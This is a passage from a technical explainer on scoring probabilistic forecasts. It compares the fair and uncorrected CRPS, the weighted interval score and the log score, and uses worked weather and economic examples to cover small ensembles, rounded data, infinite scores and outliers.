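The approximation is good with a large sample. Jordan and colleagues forecast US economic growth in the four quarters of 2014 using 20,000 draws from a Bayesian model. In each quarter, the CRPS of the draws was within about 0.01 of the CRPS of the mixture of normal distributions that the model implied. In the first quarter, for example, the scores were 3.468 and 3.457. Bosse and colleagues warn that scores estimated from small samples can be far from the exact values, especially for the log score.

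### Why small ensembles need a correction

Weather ensembles often have only 10 to 50 members, because each member requires a run of a model that takes a lot of computing power. The formulas above score the ensemble as if its members were the only possible outcomes, which penalizes small ensembles even when the system that produced them is perfect.

The error comes from the spread term. In the example with three members, three of the nine pairs match a member with itself, and their distance is always zero. The average distance between *different* members is 2, not 1.333. Using this figure gives a spread credit of 1 and a CRPS of 1.333 − 1 = 0.333, half the uncorrected score. In general, the correction replaces m² with m(m − 1):

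$$\text{CRPS}_{\text{fair}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}|x_i - y| - \frac{1}{2m(m-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ne i}|x_i - x_j|$$

Ferro and colleagues proposed this version in 2008, and in 2014 Ferro showed that it is *fair*. Under a fair score, an ensemble has the best expected score when its members come from the same distribution as the outcome. If the members are independent draws, the expected value of the corrected score doesn't depend on the size of the ensemble.

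The correction can reverse a ranking. If the m members are independent draws from the true distribution, the expected uncorrected CRPS is (1 + 1/m) times the entropy, so it is 10% too high with 10 members and 2% too high with 50. Suppose one weather service draws 10 members from the true temperature distribution, which has a standard deviation of 3 °C, and another draws 50 members from a distribution that is too wide, with a standard deviation of 4 °C. The uncorrected CRPS averages 1.86 °C for the first service and 1.78 °C for the second, so the worse system gets the better score. The fair CRPS averages 1.69 °C and 1.73 °C, which ranks them correctly. *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) uses the fair version because it compares rainfall products with different numbers of members.

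The uncorrected score also rewards overconfidence, as Roberts points out in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (2026). If the true standard deviation is 3 °C, a 10-member ensemble would get the best expected score by drawing from a distribution with a standard deviation of about 2.5 °C. If one fits a normal distribution to a small ensemble and doesn't correct for its size, the log score instead favours ensembles that are too wide, according to *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014). (Meteorologists often call the log score the ignorance score.) One can correct the log score too, but that correction is fair only if the members come from a normal distribution, a restriction the fair CRPS doesn't have.

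The fair CRPS depends on the members being independent. Roberts analysed a common way of adjusting ensembles, which shifts the ensemble mean and stretches or shrinks the members around it. The adjusted members all depend on the same sample mean, so they are no longer independent. Minimizing the fair CRPS then widens ensembles that were already reliable. When the predictable signal is strong, Roberts's formula gives a stretch of about 24% for 10 members. The fair score improves even though the forecasts get worse. Roberts found similar problems with a neural network that passes information between members.

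Other studies have avoided the fair version because their members did not meet its assumptions. *Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model* (2024) compared 200-member ensembles with a 10-member benchmark and reduced each larger ensemble to 10 of its quantiles. The comparison was still unequal, because 10 well-spaced quantiles represent a distribution better than 10 random members do. *GenCast* (2023), which presents a machine-learning weather model, uses the uncorrected CRPS. The model starts its forecasts from a limited set of estimates of the current weather, which a larger ensemble would have to reuse, so the fair score would misestimate how well a larger ensemble could perform.

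The choice also depends on the purpose of the comparison. The fair version estimates the CRPS a forecasting system would get with unlimited ensemble members, which is usually what a developer wants to know. Someone who will receive only 10 members and use them as they are may care more about the uncorrected score.

The fair version is also flawed because it gives a score of zero whenever all members but one equal the outcome, whatever the value of the last member. With an outcome of 3, an ensemble of 3, 3 and 30 gets the same perfect score as 3, 3 and 3, while the uncorrected CRPS is 3 for the first and 0 for the second. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) describes an "almost fair" score that avoids this by taking a weighted average of the fair and uncorrected versions.

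### The weighted interval score

Some forecasters publish only a few quantiles, usually as a median m and K central prediction intervals. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score (the width plus a penalty for misses) is

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = u - l + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - y,\ 0,\ y - u)$$

The maximum is the distance by which the outcome y fell outside the interval, or zero if it fell inside.

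The *weighted interval score* (WIS) combines the intervals with the absolute error of the median:

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K + \frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

Bracher and colleagues show that, with these weights, the WIS is twice the average quantile loss over the 2K + 1 published quantiles. The CRPS is twice the average over all quantile levels, so the WIS approaches it as forecasters add quantiles at evenly spaced levels. The table shows this convergence for the temperature forecast with a standard deviation of 3 °C and a reading of 18 °C.

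| Quantiles used | WIS (°C) |
|---|---|
| 3 (25%, 50%, 75%) | 2.33 |
| 9 (10%, 20%, … 90%) | 1.99 |
| 19 (5%, 10%, … 95%) | 1.90 |
| 99 (1%, 2%, … 99%) | 1.83 |
| All levels (the CRPS) | 1.81 |

Spacing the quantile levels unevenly changes the WIS. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many research teams, asked for the 19 quantiles in the table plus the 1%, 2.5%, 97.5% and 99% quantiles. For the same forecast and reading, those 23 quantiles give a WIS of 1.60 °C, because the loss at the extreme levels is small and lowers the average. WIS and CRPS values are therefore not interchangeable, and every forecast in a comparison needs the same quantiles.

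The rankings can still agree closely. Bracher and colleagues applied both scores to 26 models from the 2016/17 US influenza forecasting challenge, using the 23 quantiles for the WIS, and found that the models' average scores agreed almost perfectly.

The WIS also splits into three parts: the widths of the intervals, the penalties for overprediction, and the penalties for underprediction. In the influenza data, the KCDE and SARIMA models had intervals of similar width, but SARIMA incurred larger penalties for outcomes outside them. The average score was 0.25 percentage points for KCDE and 0.35 for SARIMA. Bosse and colleagues caution that a large penalty for overprediction doesn't prove that a model is biased, since the two penalties can be unequal even for well-calibrated forecasts.

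### Splitting the average into calibration and information

An average CRPS doesn't show why one forecaster beats another. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, split it into three parts:

$$\overline{\text{CRPS}} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

- *Uncertainty* is the average CRPS that a forecaster would get by always stating the overall distribution of the outcomes in the dataset. It measures how hard the task is and is the same for every forecaster.
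- *Miscalibration* is how much the average CRPS would fall if someone recalibrated the forecasts, replacing each one with a distribution that fits what happened after forecasts like it.
- *Discrimination* is how much better the recalibrated forecasts are than the overall distribution. It is high if the forecasts distinguish well between, say, dry days and wet ones, even if their stated probabilities are wrong.

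Arnold and colleagues applied this decomposition to one-day-ahead rain forecasts for Frankfurt Airport in 2015 and 2016, from a 52-member ensemble run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The average CRPS was 0.75 mm, which is miscalibration (0.34) minus discrimination (0.80) plus uncertainty (1.21). The forecasts were thus very informative about the next day's rain but poorly calibrated. Because the method recalibrates the forecasts on the same outcomes used to score them, 0.34 mm is probably more than a forecaster could gain by recalibrating in advance.

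The difficult step is deciding which forecasts are alike. Candille and Talagrand proposed in 2005 to group identical forecasts, but in practice almost every forecast is unique, so each group has only one outcome. That outcome becomes the recalibrated forecast, and the whole 0.75 mm counts as miscalibration. Arnold and colleagues instead use the order of the forecasts. If, for every amount of rain, one forecast gives at least as high a chance as another of exceeding it, its recalibrated version must do so too. Among all sets of recalibrated forecasts that respect this order, they choose the one with the lowest average CRPS.

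Other methods give different answers for the same forecasts, so a miscalibration figure is meaningful only alongside the method that produced it. Splitting the Brier score at each threshold and adding up the results gives a miscalibration of 0.16 mm, and doing the same with the quantile loss at each level gives 0.18 mm. Both methods check one threshold or level at a time, so they can miss errors in the distribution as a whole. A popular method that Hersbach published in 2000 is closely related to the rank histogram. The slightly modified version that Arnold and colleagues use gives only 0.08 mm, but its discrimination term can be negative, which makes no sense for a measure of information.

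The order-based method is also slower. Its running time grows with the square of the number of forecasts because it compares them in pairs, while the running time of Hersbach's method for an ensemble grows in proportion to the number of forecasts times the number of members. Arnold and colleagues still recommend their modified version of Hersbach's method for very large datasets. Normal forecasts with different standard deviations pose a further problem because their CDFs always cross, so neither is higher at every threshold. The remedy is to ignore crossings far out in the tails, where they barely affect the score.

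The order-based split doesn't work for the log score, because the recalibrated distributions are discrete and have no density. Arnold and colleagues see this as a reason to evaluate forecasts with the CRPS, and say they know of no other recalibration method for the log score with the same guarantees.

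## What happens to negative log-likelihood when a forecast has no density or the data are rounded?

Negative log-likelihood scores a forecast by its density at the outcome, but an ensemble has no density. Its CDF jumps at each member and is flat in between, so its slope, the density, would be infinite at the members and zero between them. The scoringrules software documentation page *Ensemble forecasts* points out that computing a log score therefore requires an assumption about the distribution's shape where there are no members. A set of quantiles has a similar problem, because it fixes how much probability lies between two values but not how that probability is spread.

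### Four conversions of one ensemble

The ten-member temperature ensemble from earlier has the values 10.4, 12.1, 13.0, 13.9, 14.7, 15.2, 16.1, 16.8, 18.3 and 19.9 °C. There are four usual ways to turn it into a density.

- A *normal fit* uses the mean and standard deviation of the members, here 15.04 and 2.87 °C.
- *Kernel smoothing* puts a small bell curve on each member and averages the curves. Their standard deviation is called the bandwidth, and a common rule of thumb sets it to 1.92 °C for this ensemble.
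- A *histogram* counts the members in each bin and spreads their probability evenly across it. The bins here are 2 °C wide and run from 10 to 20 °C.
- An *interpolated CDF* replaces the staircase with straight lines from one member to the next, so that each of the nine gaps holds a ninth of the probability.

The table gives the log score for three possible readings.

| Conversion | 15 °C | 18 °C | 24 °C |
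|---|---|---|---|
| Normal fit | 1.97 | 2.51 | 6.84 |
| Kernel, bandwidth 1.92 °C | 2.16 | 2.55 | 6.03 |
| Kernel, bandwidth 0.96 °C | 2.00 | 2.64 | 12.30 |
| Histogram | 2.30 | 2.30 | infinite |
| Interpolated CDF | 1.50 | 2.60 | infinite |

At 18 °C the choice of conversion makes little difference. At 15 °C the interpolated CDF does best, but only because the reading happens to fall between two members half a degree apart. At 24 °C the conversion matters more than the forecast. The nearest member is 4.1 °C away, about twice the wider bandwidth and four times the narrower one, and halving the bandwidth doubles the score. The histogram and the interpolated CDF assign zero probability beyond the outermost members, so their scores are infinite.

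The CRPS can be calculated directly from the ten members, which gives 0.67, 1.85 and 7.41 °C for the three readings. Fitting a normal distribution first gives 0.67, 1.79 and 7.34 °C.

With quantiles, the difficulty is mostly in the tails. Suppose the highest published quantile is the 95% quantile, at 19.9 °C. Someone has to decide how to distribute the remaining 5% of the probability above that temperature. Spreading it evenly up to 25 °C gives a reading of 24 °C a log score of 4.62, but spreading it only up to 23 °C makes the score infinite. The weighted interval score doesn't require this decision because it uses only the published quantiles.

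### Does a larger sample help?

Ten members are very few, and many statistical models can produce thousands of draws. In *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016) studied this case for Bayesian models, which treat each parameter as uncertain. A simulation algorithm called Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of parameters, and each set implies its own forecast distribution, often a normal one.

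The forecaster can then average the distributions that the parameter sets imply, which Krüger and colleagues call the *mixture-of-parameters* method. The average of many normal densities is itself a density, so no smoothing is necessary. Alternatively, the forecaster can draw one outcome from each distribution and treat the draws as a large ensemble, but must then choose again between a normal fit, kernel smoothing and the unsmoothed empirical distribution.

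Krüger and colleagues call a method *consistent* for a given score if the divergence between the approximation and the model's exact forecast shrinks to zero as the number of draws grows. Consistency concerns only how well the draws represent the model, so a consistent approximation to a bad model is still a bad forecast. For the CRPS, both the mixture and the raw staircase are consistent whenever the exact forecast has a finite mean. For the log score, their proof that the mixture is consistent covers only forecasts that are confined to a bounded interval and have a continuous, positive density there, although they believe the result holds more widely. Kernel smoothing needs further conditions that are hard to check in practice. The log score's divergence is very sensitive to the tails, so the tails of the small curves have to match those of the true density.

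Fitting a normal distribution to the forecast sample gives inconsistent estimates of both the CRPS and the log score unless the exact forecast is normal. The log score of the fitted distribution also ranks forecasts the same way as the Dawid–Sebastiani score of the sample, which depends only on the mean and variance. Reporting the log score of a normal fit therefore means using a score that is not strictly proper.

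Krüger and colleagues ran a simulation 1,000 times in which the exact forecast was a Student t distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails than a normal distribution. Under the log score, kernel smoothing's performance varied widely between repetitions, even with large samples. The mixture needed only 50 parameter draws to beat kernel smoothing of 20,000 simulated outcomes. Under the CRPS, it needed 150 because kernel smoothing does less badly under that score.

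Krüger and colleagues then forecast US economic growth for 74 quarters between 1996 and 2014, running the algorithm 16 times with different random seeds. The mixture's average scores varied least between runs, under both scoring rules and at every sample size. Kernel smoothing's average scores varied substantially when the sample was small, so two teams with the same model and data could have reported different results. They recommend using the mixture where it is available, and otherwise scoring the raw sample with the CRPS.

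*Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers* (Gustafsson and Villani, 2026) describes a weakness of the mixture. When the test data contain outliers, the usual estimate of the log score from parameter draws can be extremely variable and severely biased, enough to make people choose the wrong model. If only a few of the parameter sets give an outlier any appreciable density, the average depends almost entirely on how many of them the algorithm happened to draw. Because the logarithm is concave, the log of this noisy average is biased downward, which makes the penalty too high on average.

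Gustafsson and Villani get much better results by using the log marginal likelihood, which is the log of the density that the model as a whole gives to a dataset. They compute it once for all the data and once for the training data, and the difference is the log score of the test data. So one can estimate a log score well from simulation output, but it takes more care than estimating the CRPS.

### Rounded outcomes

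In other cases, the forecast has a density but the outcomes don't. Every measurement is rounded to some degree, and many quantities, such as counts, are whole numbers.

Suppose the outcomes are the integers from 0 to 9, all equally likely. A forecaster puts a tenth of the probability in a narrow strip of width w around each integer, and none elsewhere. The density inside the strips is 0.1/w, so whatever the outcome, the log score is

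$$-\log\frac{0.1}{w} = \log(10w)$$

The expected CRPS is 1.65 + w/120. The first term is the expected CRPS of the exact distribution, which puts probability 1/10 on each integer, and the second is the small increase from spreading that probability over a strip.

| Width of each strip | Log score | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 1.658 |
| 0.01 | −2.30 | 1.650 |
| 0.000001 | −11.5 | 1.650 |

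None of the three forecasts contains any information about which integer will come up, yet the log score improves without limit as the strips get narrower. A forecaster who knew every outcome in advance and issued a normal distribution centred on it, with a standard deviation of 0.5, would have a log score of 0.23. That is worse than the ignorant forecaster's score with strips of width 0.01. The CRPS ranks the two correctly, with 0.12 for the informed forecaster and 1.65 for the ignorant one.

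The proof that the log score is strictly proper assumes that the true distribution has a density. A distribution on ten integers has none, so the proof doesn't apply. For such a distribution, no forecast has the lowest expected score, because concentrating the forecast density in narrower strips around the integers always improves the score.

This can happen even if only a share q of the outcomes take exactly the same value. A forecaster can put probability q in a strip around that value, and making the strip 1,000 times narrower lowers the average log score by 6.9q. *C2FAR* (2023), which presents a neural network for forecasting time series, calls this the "density spike issue" and notes that many series are either fully discrete or continuous with clumps at particular values. Normalizing discrete data doesn't make them continuous, though the paper reports that some practitioners believe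 it does. Dividing whole numbers by 10, for example, gives multiples of 0.1, so the spikes remain possible.

Rounding causes problems when forecasts are narrower than the rounding interval, or when a model is flexible enough to produce spikes in its density. Suppose a thermometer reports whole degrees and the reading equals the mean of a normal forecast. With a standard deviation of 3 °C, the log score is 2.018 if computed from the density and 2.022 if computed from the probability of that reading. Rounding has little effect here because the density hardly changes within a degree. With a standard deviation of 0.1 °C the density gives a score of −1.38, and with 0.01 °C it gives −3.69, although both forecasts assign the reading a probability of almost 1.

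### The Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge

A machine-learning contest exposed this weakness. Quiñonero-Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues (2006) set it up to test whether learning algorithms could give good probabilistic predictions and not just single values, as they describe in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge*. Twenty groups entered before the December 2004 deadline and competed on two classification and three regression datasets. The organisers used both traditional error measures and scores for the whole distribution, which for regression meant negative log-likelihood.

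In one prediction contest, some of the regression targets were in effect discrete. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) report in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* that the organisers and two entrants, Kohonen and Suomela, both showed that one can make the log-likelihood of such data arbitrarily high by concentrating probability in vanishingly small intervals. Kohonen and Suomela, who had won on one of the regression datasets, concluded that a proper score is useful but doesn't guarantee that a contest will find the best methods. They recommended a score that takes account of distance, such as the CRPS, which avoids many of the problems they had found with the log score.

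A later contest, Gavin Cawley's Predictive Uncertainty Challenge, still used log loss for real-valued outcomes. Three of its four datasets were real data related to atmospheric prediction. *Prediction Competitions*, a post on a machine-learning blog, objected that log loss can be infinite, so its average never converges, and that the test sets were small, with 1,000 to 7,000 examples.

### Units, and comparing densities with probabilities

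A change of unit, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, shifts every log score by the same constant, so the ranking of the forecasts survives. The same is true of a more drastic change, such as forecasting the logarithm of a case count instead of the count. This adds a term that depends on the outcome but is the same for every forecast. (The CRPS doesn't have this property, and taking logarithms can change which forecast it favours.)

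Maat and Bloem (2026) argue in *Predicting integers from continuous parameters* that log-densities are comparable only between models that use the same distribution with the same parameters. This is stricter than necessary, because any two densities are comparable if they describe the same quantity in the same unit. But Maat and Bloem are right that a log-density has no natural interpretation on its own, whereas a log score based on probabilities measures how many bits are needed to communicate the outcome under an ideal code. Their example is a flight simulator that has to predict both a thrust setting and the position of a stick. The two scores can be added if both forecasts are probabilities, but if the thrust forecast is a density, the sum depends on the unit of thrust, and someone has to choose how to weight the two scores.

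A more serious mistake is to compare one model's density with another's probability. *Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (2020) describes a hypothetical radiation test kit that can only show 0 or 1, and shows 1 in 10% of cases. The true model assigns these probabilities and has an expected log score of 0.33. A wrong model, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, scores 0.27, which looks better because lower is better. The comparison is meaningless, because changing the unit from milliroentgens to roentgens would improve the wrong model's score by a further 6.9 (the logarithm of 1,000) without affecting the true model's. When the normal distribution is scored on the probability it gives to values that round to 0 or to 1, its expected score is 0.39, which is worse than the true model's.

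### Rainfall and other point masses

Daily rainfall is often exactly zero and otherwise varies continuously, so a sensible forecast combines a probability of no rain with a density for positive amounts. Suppose a forecast gives a 60% chance of a dry day and, if it rains, an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 mm. The usual solution is to score a dry day by its probability and a wet day by the exponential density multiplied by the 40% chance of rain. The negative log-likelihood is then 0.51 on a dry day and 3.53 on a day with 5 mm of rain.

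The resulting score is strictly proper as long as every forecaster treats zero in the same way. Suppose a rival instead uses a density throughout and spreads the 60% evenly between 0 and 0.1 mm. The density there is about 6 per millimetre, so the rival scores about −1.8 on dry days, 2.3 better than the first forecaster, even though its forecast describes the same belief slightly less accurately. The CRPS needs no special treatment for the point mass because a CDF can jump, and on a dry day it is 0.40 mm for the first forecaster and 0.44 mm for the rival.

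The scoringRules package that Jordan and colleagues describe computes the CRPS, but not the log score, for several *censored* distributions, which place all the probability below a limit, such as zero rainfall, at the limit itself. Bosse and colleagues' package omits the log score for discrete forecasts given as samples because the score relies on kernel smoothing, which may be particularly inappropriate for such forecasts.

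### Infinite scores and floors

If a forecast gives the outcome zero density, its log score is infinite, and so is any average that includes it. Two forecasters who each make this error once in 10,000 cases therefore tie, however much their other forecasts differ in quality. The infinite penalty can be defended when a person has declared the outcome impossible, but it is much harder to defend for an ensemble, where zero density outside the range of the members is just a side effect of how they were converted into a density.

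Organisers therefore often set a floor, or minimum value, for the density or probability, and their choice can change the ranking. Suppose forecaster A averages 2.40 on 999 cases but assigns zero probability to the outcome of the last one, while B averages 2.50 on all 1,000. A wins with an average of 2.41 if the floor is 10⁻⁶, but B wins if it is 10⁻³⁰⁰, close to the smallest positive number that computers ordinarily store, because A's average rises to 3.09.

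A floor also makes the score slightly improper. If the organisers cap the penalty for a yes-or-no event at 6.9, the score for a probability of 0.001, a forecaster does best by reporting zero for any event with a chance below about 0.27%. On average, the lower penalty when the event does not happen outweighs any extra penalty when it does. US influenza forecasting contests used such a cap.

*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), a contest to predict deaths in armed conflict, instead sorted each forecast's samples into bins, because most outcomes in such data are zero, which makes kernel smoothing particularly unstable. The scoring in effect adds one sample to each bin, so no bin is empty and no score is infinite. With 1,000 samples and 11 bins, a forecaster who put every sample in the right bin would be credited with a probability of 1001/1011. This too rewards a little exaggeration.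 A forecaster who believes that a bin has a 90% chance does best by placing about 909 of the 1,000 samples there. The distortion is small, except that a forecaster has no reason to place a sample in any bin with a chance below about 0.1%.

A forecaster can avoid infinite scores without making the score improper by mixing a small share of a very wide distribution into each forecast before submitting it. The mixture is an honest forecast if the forecaster thinks the main model could be wrong, and the log score then evaluates the size of that share along with the rest of the forecast.

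### Scoring bins, or fixing one conversion

The best reply to the rounding problem is to score the probability of the recorded value instead of the density. If outcomes are whole numbers and the forecast has the CDF F, the probability of the outcome n is

$$P(n) = F\left(n + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - F\left(n - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

and the score is −log P(n). In the example with ten integers, each strip gives its integer a probability of 0.1 for any width up to 1, so all three forecasts score 2.30 and nobody gains from narrower strips. For a bin width Δ that is small compared with the forecast's spread, P is close to the density times Δ. The two log scores then differ only by the constant log Δ, a relation that *Information-Theoretic Diffusion* (2023) uses to compare discrete and continuous models.

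Binning alone does not make the log score improper, although the VIEWS organisers object that it does because forecasters could shift their samples slightly into the most likely bin. Moving samples into a bin changes the probability the forecast gives that bin, and the log score penalizes this on average like any other misreport. *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020), which evaluates histogram forecasts of Eurozone inflation and interest rates, defines the log score on bins the same way and treats it as strictly proper. Binning does lose information about the forecast's shape within each bin, so the score is strictly proper for the bin probabilities but only proper for the full distribution.

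Ignoring where in the bin the outcome fell is harmless for rounded data, because nobody can observe it. When the data are not visibly rounded, the evaluator has to choose a bin width. Wide bins hide real differences between forecasts, while very narrow bins have the same problems as scoring the density. Binning also helps little with small ensembles. Ten members spread over one-degree bins leave many bins empty, which makes infinite scores more likely.

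The log score can still penalize a forecast heavily when the data are binned. Maat and Bloem tested several distributions for whole numbers on data such as counts of bicycles at rental stations and votes for social media posts. A discrete relative of the normal distribution often had the lowest squared error, but its log score was much worse than the others' because its tails were too thin.

*Information-Theoretic Diffusion* also uses *uniform dequantization*, which adds a random number between −½ and ½ to each whole-number outcome. The outcomes then have a density, and a forecast that puts all its density in strips of width 0.01 around the whole numbers misses 99% of them and gets an infinite score. On average, the log score of a density on these noisy outcomes is never lower than the log score of the bin probabilities, so a forecaster can no longer get an arbitrarily low score by using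 narrow spikes.

When forecasts come in different forms, the organisers of a comparison can convert them all by the same rules. Landsgesell and colleagues, for example, interpolate the CDFs of models that don't produce histograms and then cut them into bins of equal width. A common bin width limits how high a spike can be, and a common rule for the tails stops a team from gaining an advantage through cleverer smoothing. But the score then depends on the conversion as well as the forecast. An ensemble whose members stop 4 °C short of the outcome scores 12.30 with the narrower kernel in the earlier table and 6.03 with the wider one. Even if every team has to use the same kernel, the choice of kernel therefore affects how much this ensemble loses to one whose members extend further.

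## How do outliers and a wrongly assumed distribution change which forecast wins?

A single surprising outcome can make the log score and the CRPS pick different winners, and so can a wrong assumption about the shape of the distribution, even with unlimited data. The usual explanation is that the CRPS is the more robust score. For normal forecasts, the log score grows quadratically with the error, while the CRPS grows linearly. Zheng and Sun (2024), in *MVG-CRPS*, use normal forecasts and train neural networks on a score derived from the CRPS because of this linear growth, though they describe the log score's penalty as exponential. For some other forecasts, the log score grows more slowly than the CRPS.

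### How fast each score grows

The log score is minus the logarithm of the density, so it rises exactly as fast as the log-density falls in the forecast's tails. Take three forecasts that all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the outcome is y, their log scores are:

- y²/2 + 0.92 for a normal distribution.
- √2 |y| + 0.35 for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails.
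- 2 log(1 + y²) + 0.45 for a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails.

The first grows quadratically, the second linearly and the third logarithmically. Under the Student t forecast, doubling a large distance adds about 2.8 to the score, whether the outcome moves from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

The CRPS grows linearly for all three forecasts as the outcome moves far from the mean. In its distance formula, only the average distance between the forecast and the outcome depends on the outcome. When the outcome is far away, almost all of the forecast lies on one side of it, so this average is very nearly |y|, the outcome's distance from the forecast's mean. The formula's other term subtracts a constant, which is 0.56 for the normal forecast, 0.53 for the Laplace and 0.48 for the Student t.

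| Outcome | Log score, normal | Log score, Laplace | Log score, Student t | CRPS, normal | CRPS, Laplace | CRPS, Student t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.42 | 4.59 | 5.06 | 2.44 | 2.48 | 2.54 |
| 6 | 18.92 | 8.83 | 7.67 | 5.44 | 5.47 | 5.53 |
| 12 | 72.92 | 17.32 | 10.41 | 11.44 | 11.47 | 11.52 |

Moving the outcome from 6 to 12 adds 6.0 to each forecast's CRPS. It adds 54 to the normal forecast's log score, but only 2.7 to the Student t forecast's.

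Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules*, define a score's sensitivity for a given forecast as α if the score grows like |y|^α as the outcome y moves away. The *sensitivity index* is the highest sensitivity among all the forecasts under consideration. For a normal forecast, the sensitivity is 2 for the log score and 1 for the CRPS. For a Laplace forecast, it is 1 for both, which Bolin and Wallin give as a counterexample to the idea that the CRPS is always less sensitive. For a Student t forecast, the log score is less sensitive than the CRPS because it grows logarithmically, which is slower than any positive power of |y|.

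The CRPS therefore has an index of 1 for any set of forecasts with finite means, while the index of the log score depends on the forecasts. It is 4 for a density that falls off like exp(−y⁴), and a forecast confined to a fixed range has an infinite log score for any outcome outside it. The CRPS is more robust than the log score for normal forecasts, which are very common, but not for every forecast.

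Bolin and Wallin call a score *robust* only if it stays bounded however far away the outcome is, and neither the CRPS nor the negative log-likelihood does. They construct a version of the CRPS that is robust by counting every distance greater than some limit c as c. This version is still proper, but someone has to fix c in advance, in the unit of the outcome. If a forecast with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C misses by 2 °C, a limit of 10 °C would not reduce its penalty, although the miss is 20 standard deviations. Bolin and Wallin know of no proper score that limits errors relative to the true spread.

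### One bad day in a hundred

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, each repeat one forecast daily for 100 days. Both forecasts are normal distributions with mean 0, but A's standard deviation is 1 and B's is 2. The outcomes on the first 99 days come from A's distribution, and the outcome on the last day is 10. The table shows each forecaster's expected total score for the first 99 days and actual score for the last day.

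| | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score, 99 ordinary days | 140.5 | 172.0 | 31.5 |
| Log score, last day | 50.9 | 14.1 | −36.8 |
| Log score, total | 191.4 | 186.1 | −5.3 |
| CRPS, 99 ordinary days | 55.9 | 64.9 | 9.1 |
| CRPS, last day | 9.4 | 8.9 | −0.6 |
| CRPS, total | 65.3 | 73.8 | 8.5 |

B wins under the log score and A wins under the CRPS. (The ordinary days vary, so B's victory under the log score is not certain, but it would happen about 84% of the time.)

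Under the log score, the last day counts as much as 116 ordinary days. Under the CRPS it counts as much as about six, and it would count no more if the outcome had been 1,000. When the outcome is far from both forecasts, each CRPS is the distance to the outcome minus a constant, so the distance cancels in the difference between A's and B's scores. B would win under the log score if days like the last one occurred more than about once in 117 days, and under the CRPS if they occurred more than about once in seven.

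On one reading of this result, A deserved to win but lost because of a single day. A described 99 of the 100 days perfectly, and the value of 10 on the other day may have come from a broken sensor or a typing error. If so, a data error determined how the log score ranked the forecasters.

The other reading is that A was badly wrong about the tails. A's forecast implies an outcome at least this far from zero about once in 10²⁰ years. B's implies one about every 4,800 years, which also looks too rare but is far less wrong. The difference between two log scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, and on the last day that ratio favours B by a factor of about 10¹⁶. Someone using these forecasts to set the height of a sea wall would want a score that penalised A heavily.

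The scores alone can't show which reading is right, because that depends on whether the 10 really happened and how much such events matter to the user. Statisticians have long disagreed about whether a score's penalty should be unlimited, as the log score's is. According to *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025), defenders of the unlimited penalty argue that it makes forecasters assess every possible event carefully, however unlikely. Critics reply that assigning tiny probabilities just to avoid an infinite penalty is difficult and can be arbitrary.

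A third forecaster, C, could have beaten both of them on either score by giving 99% weight to A's distribution and 1% to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Under the log score, C can expect to lose at most 1.0 to A over the 99 ordinary days, and gains 42.6 on the last day. Under the CRPS, C beats A by only 0.03 out of a total of 65, so a forecaster scored by the CRPS has very little reason to add the heavier tails.

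The shape of the forecast distributions matters as much as the choice of score. Suppose A and B had kept their standard deviations but used Student t distributions with three degrees of freedom, and outcomes on the ordinary days had followed A's distribution. A's expected lead on the log score would then be 20.7 after 99 days and would shrink by only 2.0 on the last day, so A would win under the log score as well.

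An outlier can still decide a comparison under the CRPS. In an example from Bolin and Wallin, two models each forecast two quantities with normal distributions, and the outcomes are 0 and 0.5.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast (mean, standard deviation) | 0, 0.01 | 0, 0.1 |
| Second forecast (mean, standard deviation) | 5, 0.8 | 4.9, 0.85 |
| Average log score | 6.42 | 6.38 |
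| Average CRPS | 2.02 | 1.97 |

Model 1's forecast of the first quantity is right and ten times as sharp as Model 2's. On the second quantity, both models miss by more than five standard deviations. Model 2 still wins under both scores because its second forecast is very slightly less wrong. Under the log score, Model 1 beats Model 2 by 2.30 on the first quantity and loses by 2.36 on the second. Under the CRPS, it wins by only about 0.02 on the first and loses by 0.13 on the second, partly because quantities with a large spread dominate an average CRPS.

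### Why more data does not make the scores agree

With enough data, a single extreme day loses its influence unless such days recur. The CRPS and negative log-likelihood can still disagree, because each has its own measure of a forecast's distance from the true distribution, called its divergence. Both divergences are zero only for the true distribution, but they can rank other forecasts differently.

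Suppose tomorrow's temperature has a true standard deviation of 3 °C, and two forecasters have the right mean but state standard deviations of 1.5 °C and 6 °C. Their log-score divergences are 0.81 and 0.32, so the second forecaster wins under the log score. Their CRPS divergences are 0.14 °C and 0.27 °C, so the first wins under the CRPS. This example has no outliers, and more data would not change either ranking.

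Patton (2020), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, worked out when such disagreements can arise. All proper scores rank two forecasters in the same order, given unlimited data, if three conditions hold:

- One forecaster knows everything that the other knows, and something useful besides.
- Neither has to estimate any parameters from limited data.
- Both use correctly specified models, so each states the true distribution given what that forecaster knows.

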